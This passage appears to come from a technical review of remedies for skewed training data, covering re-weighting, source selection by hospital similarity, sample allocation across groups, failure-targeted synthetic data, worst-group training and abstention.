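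*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weights still help early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on 100 images of each of two handwritten digits and ten of each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions more evenly and had improved on both common and rare digits by step 70. In a simplified model, training with and without weights eventually reached the same solution.

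Weights can therefore have a lasting effect if training stops early. Byrd and Lipton also found that penalising large network parameters preserved some of the effect. A team with validation data that resembles the target can use it to choose when to stop or how strong to make the penalty. Another option is to keep most of a trained network fixed and refit only its last layer on weighted data. When Holstege and colleagues did this with image and text data, choosing the weights by validation rather than from the density ratios generally improved both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-off group. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses last-layer refitting when the layer cannot separate the training classes perfectly, which is where a trade-off remains.

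Even where weights have a lasting effect, they cannot supply the extra examples that a flexible model needs in an under-sampled region.

### Which hospital's records to add

A team with enough money or access to collect labelled data can fill the gap itself, but not every new source will help. Shen and colleagues used intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 patients from each, to predict which patients would die. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

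Adding records from a second hospital to a hospital's own training data could help a lot or do slight harm. Records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. More cases reduce variance, but they also move the training distribution toward the new source, which may be further from the target.

To choose which hospitals' records to add, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell each candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's and averaged its scores over the candidate's records. A low average means the two are hard to tell apart, so their rule is to add the hospitals with the lowest averages. For one target hospital, training on its own records gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding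 the same number of records from a mixture of all the hospitals left it unchanged.

The rule is only a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, the similarity score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model was trained at one hospital and tested at the other, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. It still did better than comparing patients' age, race and sex, or death rates, none of which had a significant correlation. The type of model also matters, since a neural network at hospital 443 improved slightly even with the three least similar hospitals.

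The rule also requires records from the target. If a team instead compares candidate sources with its skewed training set, it will pick those that most resemble the data it already has, and the gap will remain.

### How to divide the samples among groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, asked how to divide a fixed number of training cases among groups. They model the error on group g as

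σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total. The first term is what only the group's own cases can reduce, the second is what cases from any group can reduce, and δ_g is the error that remains however much data there is. If a group makes up a share γ_g of the population, the average error is lowest when its share of the training set is proportional to

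(γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose one group is 10% of the population and another is 90%, both have the same σ, and p = 1. The smaller group should then supply √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%, of the training cases. This reduces the first term of the average error by 20% compared with fair sampling. It also helps the smaller group most, although fairness is not part of the calculation. The smaller group gets more than its 10% share because extra cases reduce error fastest in the group that has the fewest.

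Rolf and colleagues tested five datasets, keeping the total number of training cases fixed while varying how they were divided between groups. Overall error barely changed over a wide range of divisions, but on the two image datasets it rose sharply when one group's share became very small. Importance weighting helped most in those extreme cases, though less than a better division would have. It made little difference to two random forests and increased the error of a model that predicted book ratings.

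They also used a small pilot sample to plan a larger collection. From 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, they estimated the terms of the formula, then chose the split with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. On average, this worked better than using equal numbers or the population's proportions. But the recommendations were unstable, and for a new collection eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots.

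Removing data can also help. In a set of 16,965 skin images from several studies, 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. Training without that study raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

A group's share of the training data sometimes hardly affects a model's accuracy on that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied this share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the data included none from that source. Both models had already trained on a random part of the full dataset, so these groups were not entirely new to them, but the pattern was similar in models trained from scratch.

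Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how a model represents the groups internally. If older and younger patients with the same diagnosis look alike to the model, then cases from one group are as useful as cases from the other. They prove a bound for two models that share the same fixed representation but learn from different mixes of groups:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

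where ε measures how far apart the two groups are in the representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. In two large radiology models, the angle of the X-ray and the type of procedure separated the images more than gender or ethnicity did. As this predicts, balancing the data by angle or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race did little. To measure ε, though, a team needs at least some labelled cases from both groups, so it cannot use this method to show that an absent group is safe to ignore.

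### More places or more samples from each

Data often come in clusters, such as patients within hospitals or robot demonstrations within rooms. Suppose we want the average of some quantity that varies between places with variance 1 and between samples from the same place with variance 1. With m places and k samples from each, the variance of our estimate is

1/m + 1/(m·k)

Taking 100 samples from each of ten places gives a variance of 0.101. Taking 1,000 samples from each place reduces this only to 0.1001, whereas taking 100 samples from each of 100 places reduces it to 0.0101. Once each place has been sampled reasonably well, nearly all the remaining error comes from the places nobody visited.

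Robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations show a similar pattern. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares training sets with different numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations. Using several objects in each environment improved performance when there were few environments, but made almost no difference when there were 16. The paper recommends collecting demonstrations in as many environments as possible, with a different object in each, and finds that 32 such pairs are generally enough for a robot to handle new objects in new places.

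This recommendation need not conflict with the image experiments described earlier, where networks failed on new combinations if each colour had appeared with only one shape. Those networks had to name the colour and the shape separately, whereas a robot picking up a cup does not need to identify the room. Seeing many rooms probably helps it learn to ignore them. The new environments also have to be relevant, since more kitchens would not prepare a robot for work outdoors.

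### Synthetic data aimed at failures

If collecting real cases is too slow, a team can generate artificial ones where its model fails. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Logics-STEM*, did this for a language model that answers science and mathematics questions. They tested the model on standard exams, collected the questions it got wrong, and searched a library of textbooks and papers for the 30 documents closest to each. Another model then wrote two new question-and-answer pairs from each document. They kept a pair if that model gave the same answer again when given only the question. They settled inconsistent answers by majority vote and kept those pairs too, as hard examples. The final set had about 30,000 pairs.

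They use the library because repeating the failed questions would put more weight on them but could not add knowledge the training distribution lacks. Chung and colleagues' synthetic cases have the same limit, because they lie close to cases already in the training set.

The method therefore relies on three kinds of existing knowledge. The exams must resemble the target well enough to reveal the important failures, the library must cover the missing subject, and the model that writes the answers must usually be right. The consistency check catches only some of that model's errors, because the model can make the same mistake twice.

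Synthetic questions based on failures on a science exam raised the score on HMMT, a mathematics competition, from 69.0% to 74.8%, but raised the other five scores by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The HMMT gain is better evidence than the 0.7-point gain on the science exam, because the failures that guided the new data came from that exam.

### When no target data can be had

A team without any target data can still prepare for a range of possible targets. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, divides the training cases into groups and minimises the highest average loss in any group. The team does not need to know how common each group will be in use.

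In the x² example with a tenth of the training cases in the lower half, the ordinary fit has an error of about 0.018 in the lower half and 0.0024 in the upper half. With a large sample and the two halves as groups, worst-group training instead finds the line x − 1/6, which has an error of 0.0056 in both. Importance weighting finds the same line, but only by using the fact that half of the test inputs lie in the lower half, which worst-group training doesn't need. The average error of this line is 0.0056 for any mix of the two halves.

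Worst-group training raises the average error if the training data were representative after all. If only a tenth of the test inputs come from the lower half, the ordinary fit has an average error of 0.0040, and worst-group training has an average error 40% higher. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues on two image datasets, worst-group training reduced the worse-off group's error more than importance weighting did, and sometimes reduced the overall error too.

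Worst-group training requires someone to define the groups, and each group must have training cases. If the lower half is absent, the highest loss is the loss in the upper half, and the method returns the line 1.5x − 0.542. The method also doesn't protect a region hidden inside a larger group. A large network can fit every training case, which leaves almost no loss in any group to balance. Rolf and colleagues therefore combined worst-group training with regularisation.

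A model can also abstain when an input looks unlike its training data and pass the case to a person. If the training data come only from the upper half, a model that abstains below 0.5 has an error of 0.00035 on the cases it answers, compared with 0.042 for a model that answers everything, but it answers only half of the cases. Abstention prevents wrong answers in the missing region but doesn't provide right ones, so people missing from the data may get no prediction.

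It also depends on noticing that an input is unfamiliar. In the malware experiments, two existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs identified harmful bias with F-scores between 0.91 and 0.96, but the researchers had set their thresholds to the best possible values, which a team without target data could not know. A detector that relies on colour would not flag a white dog as unfamiliar, because the training set contains many pale animals. A detector might also reject a rare case from a population that the training data represent fairly.

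People can start to sample the region missing from the training data by recording and labeling the cases on which the model abstains. They should also label some of the cases the model answers, because the abstentions leave out every case that the model wrongly treats as familiar.
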